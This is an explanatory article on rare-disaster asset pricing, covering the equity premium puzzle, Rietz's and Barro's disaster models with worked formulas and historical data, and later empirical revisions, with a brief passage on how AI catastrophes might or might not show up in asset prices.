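# Rare-disaster asset pricing, survivorship bias and AI catastrophe

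## What do asset prices have to do with disasters?

Rare-disaster asset pricing, a branch of financial economics, explains the high average return on stocks and the low interest rate on safe debt by a small yearly chance of a severe loss that investors live through, such as a depression or a major war. The explanation is hard to test because the disaster that investors feared may never have struck in the years for which records exist, and markets closed by revolution, as in Russia in 1917 and China in 1949, tend to drop out of the records. The theory is also relevant to the newer worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, because it shows under what conditions stock and bond prices could reflect that risk.

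### The pricing rule

An asset is a claim to future payments. Its buyer gives up some consumption today in exchange for consumption later. The value of one more unit of consumption, which economists call marginal utility, is higher when people are poorer, so the same payment is worth more if it arrives when the buyer has less.

Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, the opening chapter of a graduate textbook, derives the pricing rule from a single decision. An investor is thinking of buying slightly more of some asset. The cost is the asset's price times marginal utility today. The benefit is the payoff times marginal utility on the day the payoff arrives, averaged over everything that might happen and reduced a little for impatience. As long as the benefit is larger than the cost, the investor keeps buying. The buying stops when the two are equal, and at that point

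price = average over all outcomes of [β × (marginal utility then ÷ marginal utility now) × payoff]

where β, usually a little below 1, measures impatience. Each possible outcome therefore adds its payoff to the price, multiplied by the outcome's probability and by how badly people would want the money if it came about. Money that arrives in bad times is worth more today than the same money arriving in good times.

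A homeowner who buys fire insurance expects to lose money on it, since premiums exceed the average payout, but buys it anyway because it pays out when the house has burned down. Stocks, by contrast, tend to pay well when people are already comfortable and badly when they are short of money, so investors will hold them only at a low price. For a given payoff, a low price means a high expected return.

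An asset's expected return depends on whether it pays off in good times or bad. If a small drug company depends on one clinical trial, its shares may swing wildly, but the trial's result has nothing to do with whether the economy is in trouble. Cochrane shows that a payoff unrelated to marginal utility earns no extra return, however much it varies.

Economists usually assume that marginal utility equals consumption raised to the power −γ, where γ is risk aversion. A higher γ means that marginal utility rises more steeply as consumption falls. Halving consumption makes an extra unit worth twice as much if γ = 1 and eight times as much (2 × 2 × 2) if γ = 3. If γ = 0, an extra unit is always worth the same, so investors care only about average payoffs.

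The risk-free rate is the real (inflation-adjusted) return on an asset that pays the same in every state of the world in which debtors honour their contracts. Short-term government debt is the usual stand-in, but an imperfect one. In a 2006 article on rare disasters, the economist Robert Barro models a government bill as safe in normal times but partly defaulting on rare occasions. The equity premium is the expected return on stocks minus the expected return on safe short-term government debt.

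### A two-state example

Suppose consumption has a 98 percent chance of staying the same next year and a 2 percent chance of halving in a disaster. Investors have a risk aversion of 3 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, no impatience. One claim pays 1 in either case. Another pays 1 in an ordinary year and 0.5 in a disaster.

| | Ordinary year | Disaster year | Price today | Average payoff | Expected return |
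|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 98% | 2% | | | |
| Worth of one unit of consumption | 1 | 8 | | | |
| Safe claim pays | 1 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.00 | −12.3% |
| Risky claim pays | 1 | 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.99 | −6.6% |

The price of the safe claim is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 8 = 1.14. The disaster has a 2% chance of happening but accounts for 0.16 of that price, about a seventh. The price of the risky claim is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 8 × 0.5 = 1.06. On average the risky claim pays 0.01 less than the safe one, but it sells for 0.08 less because the shortfall comes in the disaster, when people most want the money. The risky claim's expected return is about 5.7 percentage points higher, and that gap is the equity premium in this example.

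Both returns are negative because the example leaves out impatience and economic growth. These push all returns up, since people who want to spend now or expect to be richer later need a reward for saving. The example still shows the other half of the disaster explanation. People who fear the bad year bid up the price of the safe claim, which lowers the interest rate.

The gap is very sensitive to how steeply marginal utility rises. It shrinks to about 1 point with γ = 1 and vanishes with γ = 0. It is even more sensitive to the depth of the fall. With γ back at 3 and the probability still 2 percent, if consumption and the risky claim each lose 10 percent in the bad year instead of 50, the gap is about 0.07 of a point, roughly one-eightieth of what it is with the 50 percent loss.

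### The equity premium puzzle

Economists turned to disasters because ordinary economic fluctuations could not explain how much stocks had earned. Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, set out the problem using American data from 1889 to 1978. Stocks returned an average of 6.98 percent a year after inflation, 6.18 percentage points more than the 0.80 percent on relatively safe short-term debt (commercial paper in the early decades, Treasury bills from 1931).

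They then calculated how large a premium the pricing rule would produce. Their model economy has one representative household, whose consumption each year either grows by 5.4 percent or shrinks by 1.8 percent. They chose those two figures, and the odds of moving between them, so that the model matched American consumption growth in its average, variability and slight tendency to alternate. They tried every value of γ up to ten and every degree of impatience, and kept the combinations that gave a risk-free rate between 0 and 4 percent. The largest premium among these was 0.35 percent.

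Sampling error does not explain the gap between the model and the observed premium. The standard error on the observed premium was 1.76 percentage points, so a figure two standard errors lower would still be about 2.7 percent, more than seven times the highest premium the model could produce. Mehra and Prescott also allowed for companies' fixed commitments, such as wages, which concentrate risk on shareholders, but this raised the model's premium by less than a tenth of a point.

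The cap of 10 on risk aversion (γ) matters a good deal, as Mehra and Prescott acknowledged, because with a high enough γ the model can match almost any pair of returns. They defended the cap with studies of portfolios, farming, saving and business cycles, most of which had put γ at 2 or below. Their later review, *The Equity Premium in Retrospect* (2003), reports that most studies indicate a value close to 3. It also gives a simple version of the calculation, in which the premium is roughly γ times the variance of consumption growth. That variance is about 0.00125, so a γ of 3 gives a premium of about 0.4 percent.

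Raising γ creates a second problem. A highly risk-averse household in this model also dislikes having less now than later, so when the economy is growing it wants to borrow against its future income, and only a high interest rate will stop it. With γ at ten and very little impatience, the later calculation gives a risk-free rate of 12.7 percent and a premium of only 1.4 percent. The 1985 paper had already suggested that the real puzzle might be why the risk-free rate was so low. Using fifty years of postwar American data, in which consumption was much steadier, Cochrane finds that matching the stock market's reward for risk would take a γ of at least 50, which implies more risk aversion than most people show.

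The puzzle persists in newer data. In *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026) put the real return from 1900 to 2025 at 6.6 percent a year on American stocks and 0.5 percent on Treasury bills. These are compound returns, so they are not directly comparable with the simple averages of 1985. An investment that doubles one year and halves the next has a simple average return of 25 percent a year but a compound return of zero. For assets as volatile as stocks, the simple average is about 2 percentage points higher than the compound return, so the gap between stocks and bills would be wider than 6.1 points if measured with simple averages, as in 1985.

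In the worst possible year of the 1985 model, consumption falls 1.8 percent, which at γ = 3 makes a unit worth about 6 percent more. A version with four kinds of year allowed a fall of 3.3 percent, but this raised the largest premium only from 0.35 to 0.39. Neither version has a state like the one in the two-state example, where a unit is worth eight times as much. Rietz (1988) replied in *The Equity Risk Premium* by adding a rare crash to the model, and Barro revived the idea in 2006 using the output records of 35 countries.

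Cochrane leaves other explanations open. People may be far more risk averse than economists suppose, the model may be badly wrong in some other way, or the stock returns of the last half-century may have been largely good luck. Luck is hard to separate from disaster risk, since a market that faced a real danger but escaped it will also show high returns.

### A ladder of outcomes

"Disaster" covers events that affect prices in quite different ways, and it helps to rank them by what they leave standing.

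A recession is the mildest case. Consumption dips by a few percent, courts and exchanges stay open, and debts still fall due. By the arithmetic above, ordinary recessions do little to explain the equity premium. In the baseline simulation of *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (Barro, 2007), society would give up around 1.5 percent of its output every year to remove the usual economic fluctuations and as much as 20 percent to remove the small chance of a major collapse. These figures depend on a model that Barro chose partly because it fits asset prices, so they are not independent evidence that investors fear disasters. Within the model, though, they show that rare disasters account for much more of the harm from risk than ordinary fluctuations do.

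The next case is a survivable disaster, a sudden fall in consumption of roughly 10 percent or more, after which investors, property rights and markets still exist. The Great Depression is the standard American example. According to Rietz's figures, real consumption per person had dropped to 78 percent of its 1929 level by 1933. At γ = 3, that drop makes a unit of consumption worth about twice as much as in 1929. The fall took four years, and researchers disagree about whether to treat it as one shock or several.

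*Disaster Risk and its Implications for Asset Pricing* (Tsai and Wachter, 2015) distinguishes a disaster from a merely large shock by whether its probability can be estimated from calm years. If consumption growth followed a normal distribution, its small yearly movements would be enough to estimate the chance of a big one. With the mean and standard deviation of the 1889–1978 data, a one-year fall of 25 percent would lie more than seven standard deviations below the mean and would practically never happen. Disasters do not follow that distribution, so investors may reasonably fear one even after decades without one, and an economist who looks only at those decades will have trouble showing that they are wrong.

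The next level up is a general loss of property rights. Most people are still alive and many are desperately poor, so marginal utility is very high, but old claims now pay their owners nothing. Mehra and Prescott recount how this happened to holders of Czarist bonds and of pre-communist Chinese debt when communist governments took over. An asset that had looked safe in every recession then paid no more than a share in a nationalised factory.

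At the top of the ladder, all investors are dead. The pricing rule values a payment by what it is worth to the person who receives it, and nobody is left to receive it. The top two rungs are both terminal events, after which no financial claim is worth anything to its holder. They are worse than a depression, but for this reason they move prices differently.

AI could in principle cause harm on any of these rungs. A partial AI catastrophe is severe harm caused by AI that leaves many people alive and some financial claims enforceable. One example would be a pandemic from a pathogen designed with an AI system's help. It might kill several percent of the population, cut consumption by a fifth and shut exchanges for a month, which would place it among the survivable disasters. Another would be a small group using AI to seize power in one large country and cancelling all private shareholdings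 there, while markets elsewhere went on trading. That would be a total loss for anyone whose wealth was all in that country, and a heavy but partial one for an investor with assets around the world.

Investors who believed there was a real chance of either event would have a reason to pay more now for claims likely to survive it and less for those likely to fail. But an investor who expected human extinction would have no use for a claim that paid out afterwards. Which AI catastrophes could affect market prices, and which could not, however probable they became?

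## How can a small chance of a severe loss explain high stock returns and low interest rates?

The two-state example used invented numbers. An explanation of actual returns needs a probability and size of loss that fit the historical record, and a γ within the range that people's behaviour supports. Rietz searched for combinations of these values that would explain the returns. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) then estimated the probability and size of the losses from a hundred years of output figures.

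### Rietz's crash state

Mehra and Prescott's model economy had good years and poor years, with growth a little above or below average. Rietz added crash years and changed nothing else. Every normal year carries the same small chance that a crash will follow. A crash never strikes twice in a row, and the year after it is as likely to be good as poor. Growth then returns to normal but does not speed up to make up for the loss, so after a crash that halves output, the economy needs about 38 years of average growth to reach its old level.

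For each crash probability, Rietz adjusted the good and poor years so that consumption growth, crashes included, matched the American data for 1889–1978 in its average, its variability and its slight tendency to alternate between high and low. Matching these data limits how likely a crash can be. For a crash that halves output, the highest yearly probability that fit these data was 0.4 percent. At 0.5 percent, crashes alone would account for practically all the variability in the data, leaving almost none for ordinary booms and recessions.

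Rietz then ran a fine grid search over crash probabilities, values of γ up to 10 and degrees of impatience, and kept only the combinations that gave a risk-free rate between 0 and 3 percent. The table shows some of those that also gave an equity premium between 5 and 7 percent.

| What happens in a crash | Yearly probability of a crash | γ needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output halves | 0.02% | 8.85–9.00 |
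| Output halves | 0.1% | 6.35–6.85 |
| Output halves | 0.4% | 4.70–5.15 |
| Consumption falls by a quarter | 0.8% | 9.75–10 |
| Consumption falls by a quarter | 1.4% | 8.15–9.05 |
| Almost all output is lost | 0.03% | 1.30–1.35 |
| Almost all output is lost | 0.1% | 1.00–1.05 |

Some combinations come close to the American averages of 0.80 percent for the risk-free rate and 6.18 percent for the premium. For example, a 0.3 percent chance of a halving, a γ of 5.3 and mild impatience give a rate of 0.89 percent and a premium of 6.15 percent. Mehra and Prescott's versions, which had no crash, never produced a premium of even half a percent at an acceptable interest rate.

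When consumption falls by only a quarter in a crash, the largest premium jumps from 0.27 percent to 6.37 percent as the annual probability of a crash rises from 0.7 to 0.8 percent. The jump occurs because the search excludes any γ that pushes the risk-free rate above 3 percent. In a growing economy, a high γ raises the rate, while fear of a crash lowers it. When the probability is below 0.8 percent, that fear is too weak to keep the rate within the limit at any γ high enough to produce a sizeable premium.

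The solution's plausibility depends on which crash investors had in mind. Rietz defended the halving by pointing to American industrial production, which fell to 52 percent of its 1929 level by 1932. But marginal utility depends on consumption, which fell by 22 percent over four years. This is closer to the milder crash, for which the model requires a γ above 8. The near-total loss requires a γ of only about 1, but Rietz described it as "unprecedented, but conceivable". The largest fall in output that Barro mentions is 75 percent, in Iraq between 1987 and 1991.

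### Mehra and Prescott's reply

Mehra and Prescott (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium: A Solution?*, replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Monetary Economics* and did not accept that the crash resolved the puzzle. Their objection starts from the theory's implication that, even in calm years, real interest rates should fall when fear of a crash grows and rise when it fades, because that fear raises the price of safe assets. In the two-state example, raising the probability of disaster from 2 to 4 percent increases the price of the safe claim from 1.14 to 1.28.

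Mehra and Prescott looked for periods in which the fear of disaster must have changed. People probably thought another depression quite likely just after the Second World War and less likely as the years passed, so real interest rates should have risen, but they did not. If people feared nuclear war instead, they must have thought it unlikely before 1945, and more likely before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than after it. Real rates did not follow that pattern either.

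A theory built on an event that has hardly ever happened can explain almost any premium, because the economist can choose the crash freely. Rietz's search, for example, produced a premium of 104 percent a year with a 0.4 percent chance of a halving and a γ just under 10. The theory therefore needs a further prediction, such as the one about interest rates, because only a further prediction can show that the choice of crash was wrong.

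The objection relies on assumptions about what investors feared in 1946 and 1962, which nobody measured. Barro doubts that the end of World War II made a depression seem more likely. He also argues that the risk of nuclear war puts repayment of government bills in doubt as well, which pushes their yield up.

### Barro's model, step by step

Barro thought most economists had dismissed Rietz because they believed the argument needed bigger and more frequent crashes than history contained. To answer them, Barro needed a model simple enough to include historical losses of many different sizes. The model's economy has a fixed number of fruit trees. Nobody can store the fruit or plant more trees, so consumption always equals output, and a stock is a claim on the fruit.

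**Growth.** Output changes from one year to the next according to

log(output next year) = log(output this year) + g + u + v

where g is normal growth, 2.5 percent a year. The term u stands for ordinary fluctuations. It follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, which is 2 percent. The term v is zero in most years, but with probability p a disaster strikes and v equals log(1 − b), which cuts output by the share b. Output follows a random walk, meaning that it has no tendency to return to its old path, so a disaster lowers it for good. The odds are the same every year, whatever happened the year before.

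**The first-order condition.** Dividing both sides of the pricing rule by the asset's price turns it into a statement about returns:

1 = average of [β × (consumption next year ÷ consumption now)^−γ × R]

where R is one plus the asset's return. Economists call this a first-order condition, because it describes the point at which the investor stops buying. It applies to stocks and bills alike.

**A bill that never defaults.** The return on such a bill is the same in every state, so R comes out of the average and the condition gives it directly. When the time step is very short, the result is

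risk-free rate = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² − p[E(1−b)^−γ − 1]

Here ρ is the yearly rate of impatience, which Barro sets at 3 percent, and E denotes the average over disasters of different sizes. Impatience and growth make people less willing to save, so the terms ρ and γg raise the interest rate. The remaining terms lower it because people also save as a precaution against ordinary fluctuations and against disasters. A disaster makes one unit of consumption worth (1−b)^−γ times as much as before, so the last term is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the average proportional increase in that value.

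With γ = 4 and no disasters, the risk-free rate is 3 + 10 − 0.3, or 12.7 percent. This is the problem that Mehra and Prescott encountered, and it comes almost entirely from the γg term.

**A bill that sometimes defaults.** Barro assumes that a disaster brings a partial default with probability f (his article uses the letter q), and that the default then destroys the share b of the bill's value, the same share that stockholders lose. Inflation counts as default, since it lets a government repay in money that buys less. A defaulting bill delivers 1 − b units in the disaster, each worth (1−b)^−γ, which makes (1−b)^(1−γ) altogether. Allowing for this, and for the average loss from default, gives

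expected return on bills = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² − p[(1−f)E(1−b)^−γ + fE(1−b)^(1−γ) + fEb − 1]

**Stocks.** A stock pays out of next year's output, so in a disaster it always delivers only 1 − b of what its owner would otherwise have received. The same condition gives

expected return on stocks = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² + γσ² − p[E(1−b)^(1−γ) + Eb − 1]

**The premium.** Subtracting the return on bills from the return on stocks removes impatience and growth, which affect both equally. What remains is

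equity premium = γσ² + p(1−f)[E(1−b)^−γ − E(1−b)^(1−γ) − Eb]

The first term, γσ², is the reward for ordinary fluctuations and is essentially all that Mehra and Prescott's model contained. With γ = 4 and σ = 2 percent, it equals 0.16 percent. The rest is the reward for disasters. It grows in proportion to p, because investors demand twice the compensation for a danger that is twice as likely. It shrinks as f rises, because a bill that fails along with stocks leaves its owner no better off than a stockholder.

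The term E(1−b)^−γ inside the brackets is what a bill is worth to its owner in a disaster if it pays in full, and E(1−b)^(1−γ) is what a stock is worth. The difference between them is the advantage of holding the bill. Part of that advantage comes from the average loss on stocks in a disaster, Eb, which would matter even to someone indifferent to risk. The formula subtracts Eb because an expected return already allows for average losses.

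The bracket simplifies to the average of b × [(1−b)^−γ − 1]. The first factor is how much a stockholder loses in a disaster, and the second is how much more a unit of consumption is worth then than in normal times. The formula gives a premium of 7 points for the two-state example, compared with 5.7 in the table, because the formula treats time as continuous while the table treats a year as one step.

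### Sixty disasters

To find p and b, Barro used the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for output per person in the twentieth century. They cover twenty of the richer countries, plus eight in Latin America and seven in Asia. Barro looked for falls of 15 percent or more and measured each from start to finish, however many years it took. He reasoned that a country entering a war or a financial crisis enters a period when large losses are much more likely than usual. The number of such periods gives p, and the total loss in each gives b.

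The search found 65 falls. Barro left out five that followed the end of a war, when governments cut military spending but households, except possibly in Canada, did not consume less. The other 60, spread over 35 countries and 100 years, imply a probability p of 1.7 percent a year. The average loss was 29 percent. Output fell by at least 30 percent in 24 cases, and by at least 45 percent in ten of those. The worst losses, 64 percent, occurred in Germany and Greece around the Second World War. The only US event was the 31 percent fall of 1929–1933.

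The 15 percent cut-off makes little difference. Another 21 falls lay between 10 and 14 percent, and including them raises the model's premium by only 0.03 of a point. Using output instead of consumption is a bigger compromise, which Barro accepted because long consumption records were scarce. Governments bought much more during wars, so households probably lost a larger share of their consumption than the output figures show.

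The behaviour of stocks and bills in these episodes determined f. The figures below are average real returns per year.

| | Stocks | Bills |
|---|---|---|
| Great Depression | −15.3% | +7.5% |
| Depressions after 1945 | −27.8% | +6.7% |
| First World War | −16.0% | −9.0% |
| Second World War | −13.5% | −18.0% |

Bills protected their owners in depressions. American prices fell by 9 percent in 1931 and 11 percent in 1932, so each dollar the Treasury repaid bought more than the dollar investors had lent. In wars, however, bills did about as badly as stocks, usually because of inflation. Belgium and the Netherlands avoided open default after the Second World War but forced bondholders to accept assets they could not easily sell. Germany exchanged its old currency for a new one at ten to one in 1948.

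Barro counted 25 of the 60 events (42 percent) as wars in which the country was directly involved and bills were likely to lose part of their value, and he set f at 0.4. Little return data supports this choice. Each average in the table uses three to nine cases, and both stock and bill returns were available for only 21 of the 60 events.

### What the model produces

The baseline calculation uses p = 1.7 percent, f = 0.4, γ = 4 and the 60 historical losses. The other columns of the table change one value at a time.

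| | No disasters | Baseline | γ = 3 | p = 2.5% | f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return on stocks | 12.8% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 4.4% | 7.1% |
| Expected return on bills | 12.7% | 3.5% | 6.1% | −0.7% | 2.9% |
| Premium | 0.16% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| Premium with leverage | 0.24% | 5.4% | 2.4% | 7.8% | 6.3% |

In this model, the risk of disasters lowers the expected return on stocks from 12.8 to 7.1 percent, because frightened households want to save more and will accept a smaller return on everything they own. The return on bills falls further, by about 9 percentage points, because bills offer better protection. This larger fall in the return on bills explains both the premium on stocks and the low interest rate.

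Leverage, which here means company debt, accounts for the last row. Suppose a firm has assets of 150, of which lenders supplied 50 and shareholders 100. If the assets fall by 30 percent, or 45, the firm still owes its lenders 50, so the shareholders lose 45 percent. Debt equal to half of equity, roughly the American ratio at the time, therefore multiplies the premium by 1.5. This ratio also just meets Barro's requirement that companies never go bankrupt, because the worst loss of 64 percent leaves the firm with 54, slightly more than the 50 it owes.

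Over long periods, the equity premium in seven large economies averaged about 7 percent, and bills earned about zero after inflation, though they earned 1.7 percent after 1954. The baseline model explains most of the premium but predicts too high a bill rate. Barro notes that stockholders may carry more risk than company debt alone implies, for example if wages take a larger share of output in bad times. Doubling the effective leverage would raise the premium to 7.2 percent, but he does not model what would cause the increase in leverage.

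The result also depends heavily on γ. Barro considers values from 2 to 5 reasonable, partly because a γ much above 4 would imply lower saving rates than countries have. His baseline of 4 is therefore near the upper limit of what he finds plausible. With γ = 3, the value most studies support according to Mehra and Prescott's later review, the premium with leverage is only 2.4 percent and bills pay 6.1 percent. That premium is still many times what the model gives without disasters, where a premium of 7 percent would require a γ of 175.

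Barro checked two of the model's simplifications. The model treats disasters as instantaneous, but real ones lasted for years in which the economy would otherwise have grown. Counting that missed growth as part of the loss raises the average loss from 29 to 35 percent and the premium without leverage from 3.6 to 6.4 percent. Letting each disaster last three to five years then lowers the premium to between 3.8 and 4.6 percent. Barro also tried a version in which people can plant new trees and disasters destroy trees instead of lowering their yield. The disaster part of the premium is the same, except that this version leaves out defaults on bills.

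### Why severity dominates

The premium is proportional to the probability of a disaster but grows much faster than the size of the loss. With γ = 4 and bills that never default, a 1 percent yearly chance of disaster has the following effects.

| Share of consumption lost | Worth of one unit in the disaster | Points added to the premium |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 3.2 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 16 | 7.5 |
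| 64% | 60 | about 37 |

In the 50 percent row, a unit of consumption is worth 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times as much as before, an increase of 15 times its usual value. The stockholder loses half of each unit invested, so the premium is the 1 percent probability times half of 15, or 7.5 percentage points. Doubling the loss from 25 to 50 percent raises the premium fourteenfold, because the stockholder loses twice as much and values each lost unit far more.

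Barro shows the same thing by calculating how likely disasters must be to produce a premium of 7 percent with leverage and f = 0.4. If γ is 4 and every disaster cuts output by half, a probability of 1.0 percent a year is enough. If every disaster cuts output by a quarter, the probability has to be 13.9 percent, or about one disaster every seven years, which is more often than any country in his data had them.

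Large gains do not cancel out large losses. Barro notes that adding windfalls as big and as frequent as the disasters hardly changes the results. At γ = 4, a 50 percent rise in consumption reduces the value of an extra unit of consumption to about a fifth of what it was. A 1 percent chance of such a windfall adds 0.4 percentage points to the equity premium, while a 1 percent chance of consumption halving adds 7.5 points.

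For this reason, the average disaster is a poor guide to the premium. If all 60 disasters had been falls of exactly 29 percent, the model would give a premium of about 1 percent before leverage instead of 3.6. By Barro's formula, the ten falls of 45 percent or more, all from the Second World War, account for about 85 percent of the disaster part of the premium, and Germany and Greece alone account for more than a third. The explanation therefore requires investors in countries like the United States to believe that what happened to Germany, Greece, Japan and Korea in the 1940s could happen in their own countries.

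This concentration also makes the treatment of default more important than it looks. Barro assumes that bills are as likely to fail in a mild disaster as in a severe one, but he derived f from 25 wartime events, which include all ten of the worst falls. If bills lost as much as stocks in exactly those 25 events and paid in full in the other 35, they would offer no advantage over stocks in the worst disasters. The same formula would then give a premium of roughly 0.6 percent before leverage, or 1 percent with it. American investors may have had good reason to trust their own government's bills even in a major war. But their country had not suffered destruction on the German or Greek scale, so to demand a larger premium they would have had to fear losses as large as those abroad while still expecting their own government to honor its debt.

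### When the danger changes

If the probability of disaster (p) rises, the model predicts a lower bill rate, a prediction that Mehra and Prescott thought history had refuted. At the baseline values, each increase of 0.1 percentage points in p lowers the expected return on bills by about half a percentage point. A greater fear of default (f) raises the rate, so a war that increases both p and f could move it either way. Barro calculates that a war that raises p from 1.7 to 1.8 percent will still lower the rate unless f rises from 0.40 to at least 0.49.

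Barro found some support for the prediction in American wars. He estimated that the expected real return on short-term debt fell from 6.3 percent in 1860 to −6.6 percent in 1864, from 2.6 percent in 1914 to −5.7 percent in 1918, and from 0.6 percent in 1939 to −6.8 percent in 1942. The main exception was the Vietnam War. Many economic models predict the reverse, because a sudden surge in government borrowing and spending should raise interest rates. Others had suggested that patriotism and rationing made people save more, but Barro thought the pattern was too widespread to be explained by special wartime causes.

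These estimates depend on a guess about how much inflation investors expected. Market interest rates barely moved in most of the wars while inflation rose, so the expected real rate fell only if lenders expected the inflation. For the years before 1947, Barro estimated expected inflation from the previous year's inflation. For the early 1930s, this method gives expected real rates of 5 to 7 percent, when fear of disaster should have lowered them. Barro replies that investors did not foresee the deflation of those years, and commodity futures prices support this. But if the method misjudged expected inflation in the Depression, it could also have done so in wartime.

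Inflation-indexed government bonds avoid the problem because their real return is known in advance. The United States first issued them in 1997. The ten-year real yield averaged 3.8 percent from then until August 2001 and 2.2 percent from October 2001 to August 2005, after the September 11 attacks and during the wars that followed. Part of that decline came before the attacks. The yield fell from 4.2 percent in May 2000 to 3.3 percent in August 2001, perhaps because the internet boom had ended.

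A greater risk of disaster can raise stock prices. It gives households a reason to move from stocks into bills, but it also makes them want to save more in total. If γ is above 1 and the risk is worldwide, the second effect is stronger and stock prices rise. In the baseline, stocks cost 19.6 times their yearly earnings, and raising p to 2.5 percent increases that multiple to 37. If the risk is limited to one country whose investors can buy assets abroad, that country's stock prices fall.

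The odd result for a worldwide danger depends on the assumption in Barro's model that a single parameter, γ, measures both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to let consumption vary over time. People with a high γ therefore try hard to save when the future becomes more dangerous, and since the number of trees is fixed, they bid up the price.

With the disaster probability p fixed, the model also makes stock returns far too steady. Over long periods that include disasters, the standard deviation of its returns without leverage is about 5 percent a year, compared with 23 percent for actual returns in the seven large economies. Barro calculated that p would have to vary with a standard deviation of about 0.34 percentage points a year for price-earnings ratios to vary as much as they have in the United States. This would make the bill rate vary by 1.8 points a year, which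 matches the American record, but he left building a model with a varying p to later work.

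## Does the disaster explanation fit the evidence?

Barro uses 60 falls in output, treats each as a sudden and permanent loss, and assumes a constant yearly risk of disaster. Economists have since revised these choices to fit the historical record more closely, and several of the revisions make the premium harder to explain.

### Better records of past disasters

Maddison, whose output figures Barro used, sometimes filled gaps in wartime records by interpolating between adjacent years or borrowing from other countries. The pricing rule also requires data on consumption, not output. Barro and the economist José Ursúa therefore assembled new annual series, which cover consumption in 28 countries and output in 40 and begin before the First World War. In *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, Barro and Ursúa (2011) review the results after adding Russia, Turkey and China, which had very large losses.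 Some of the peak-to-trough falls were as follows.

| | Fall in consumption | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, First World War and civil war | 71% | 62% |
| Japan, Second World War | 64% | 50% |
| Turkey, First World War | 49% | 45% |
| Germany, Second World War | 41% | 74% |
| United States, Great Depression | 21% | 29% |
| United Kingdom, Second World War | 17% | less than 10% |

The new series show that consumption fell further than output, as Barro suspected, in most of the wartime cases in the table, but not in Germany.

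Barro and Ursua count every fall of 10 percent or more as a disaster, and find 125 in consumption and 183 in output. The average loss is 22 percent for consumption and 21 percent for output, and a country has a 3.6 or 3.7 percent chance of entering a disaster each year. That probability is about twice Barro's earlier figure, partly because the threshold is lower. The financial crisis of 2008–2009 added no cases because no country in the sample lost as much as 10 percent.

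With these losses, a γ of about 3.5 produces a premium of 5 percent before leverage, close to the historical premium after removing the effect of company debt. The required γ is similar for consumption and output, for rich countries alone, and for a threshold of 15 percent, but it rises if the largest disasters are left out. The 3.5 figure assumes that bills always pay in full. With Barro's earlier default probability of 0.4, the same γ would produce a premium of only about 3 percent. Without default, his older data would imply a γ of about 3.8, so the better records help the explanation only a little.

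Barro and the economist Tao Jin tried to allow for disasters worse than any on record. They fitted a power law, which describes how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Their estimate for consumption implies that disasters become about 16 times rarer with each further halving of the consumption that remains. At γ = 3, each halving makes a unit of consumption worth eight times as much, so more extreme disasters add progressively less to the premium. At γ = 4, the two effects would cancel, so the contributions would not shrink and the premium would be infinite. Extreme disasters add enough that a γ of 3 can match the observed premium, but part of that premium then comes from losses that no country in the data has suffered.

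All these estimates pool countries and periods as if everyone faced the same risk. Without pooling, there would be too few disasters to estimate that risk, but pooling means assuming that an American investor in 1990 judged the danger from the experience of Russia in 1917.

### When the loss takes several years

The average disaster in these records took more than three and a half years to reach its lowest point. The economists Christian Julliard and Anisha Ghosh argued in 2012 that most of Barro's result comes from treating such a disaster as one sudden fall.

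Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2010), in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, describe how Julliard and Ghosh estimated the first-order condition directly from consumption and returns. Julliard and Ghosh used generalized empirical likelihood, a family of techniques that does not assume any particular distribution for consumption. These techniques assign a probability to each observed year, keeping the probabilities as close to equal as possible while satisfying the pricing rule. If the rule holds only if the bad years are given implausibly high probabilities, the evidence counts against the model. Julliard and Ghosh used annual changes in consumption instead of total changes from peak to trough and, unlike Barro, doubted that rare events could explain the premium.

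Tsai and Wachter use an example based on the Great Depression to show how much the timing matters. A 1 percent yearly chance of losing 25 percent of consumption at once gives a premium of 4.8 percent if γ is 10.5. If the same loss is instead treated as a 4 percent yearly chance of losing 7 percent, the premium drops to 0.31 percent. To get back to 4.8 percent, γ would have to be about 40.

The second version, however, treats the four bad years as unrelated, whereas in a real depression or war one bad year makes another much more likely. An investor who sees the first fall of 7 percent has reason to expect more. In Barro's 2006 model this expectation has no effect on marginal utility, which depends only on what people consume today. Tsai and Wachter reply that a slow disaster can produce a premium about as large as a sudden one if bad years come in clusters and people also care about what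 today's news means for their future.

Economists represent this concern with recursive preferences, developed by Larry Epstein, Stanley Zin and Philippe Weil. These use γ for risk aversion and a separate number, ψ, for people's willingness to move consumption from one year to another. If the interest rate rises by one point, people with ψ = 2 plan for consumption to grow two points faster, while people with ψ = 0.25 plan for it to grow a quarter of a point faster. In the older model, ψ must equal 1/γ. When γ is greater than 1/ψ, bad news about the future makes an extra unit of consumption worth more now, even before consumption has fallen much.

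Julliard and Ghosh's approach also relies on stock returns from the years when consumption fell, which are the years with the worst data. Stock prices are missing for Belgium in both world wars and for Spain from 1936 to 1940. Germany controlled share prices from 1943 until 1948. Barro and Ursua report that consumption and stock returns move together closely enough to explain the average return on stocks only if a crash can be matched with a fall in consumption that came somewhat earlier or later, rather than within the same fixed period. They accept that this flexibility is convincing only if a model explains the gap in timing.

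### Recoveries

Nakamura and colleagues, including Barro and Ursúa, estimated such a model from 2,685 annual observations of consumption in 24 countries. In the model, a country is either in a normal state or in a disaster each year, and a world disaster can push many countries into disaster at once. Part of the consumption lost in a disaster gradually returns, and the rest of the loss is permanent. They estimated from the data when each disaster began and ended, how deep it was and how much of the loss was permanent.

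In the average disaster, consumption reaches its low point after about six years, about 30 percent below its normal path, and later recovers about half of that loss. It falls only about 10 percent in the first year, but uncertainty rises sharply, with a standard deviation of consumption growth of 12 percent a year while the disaster lasts.

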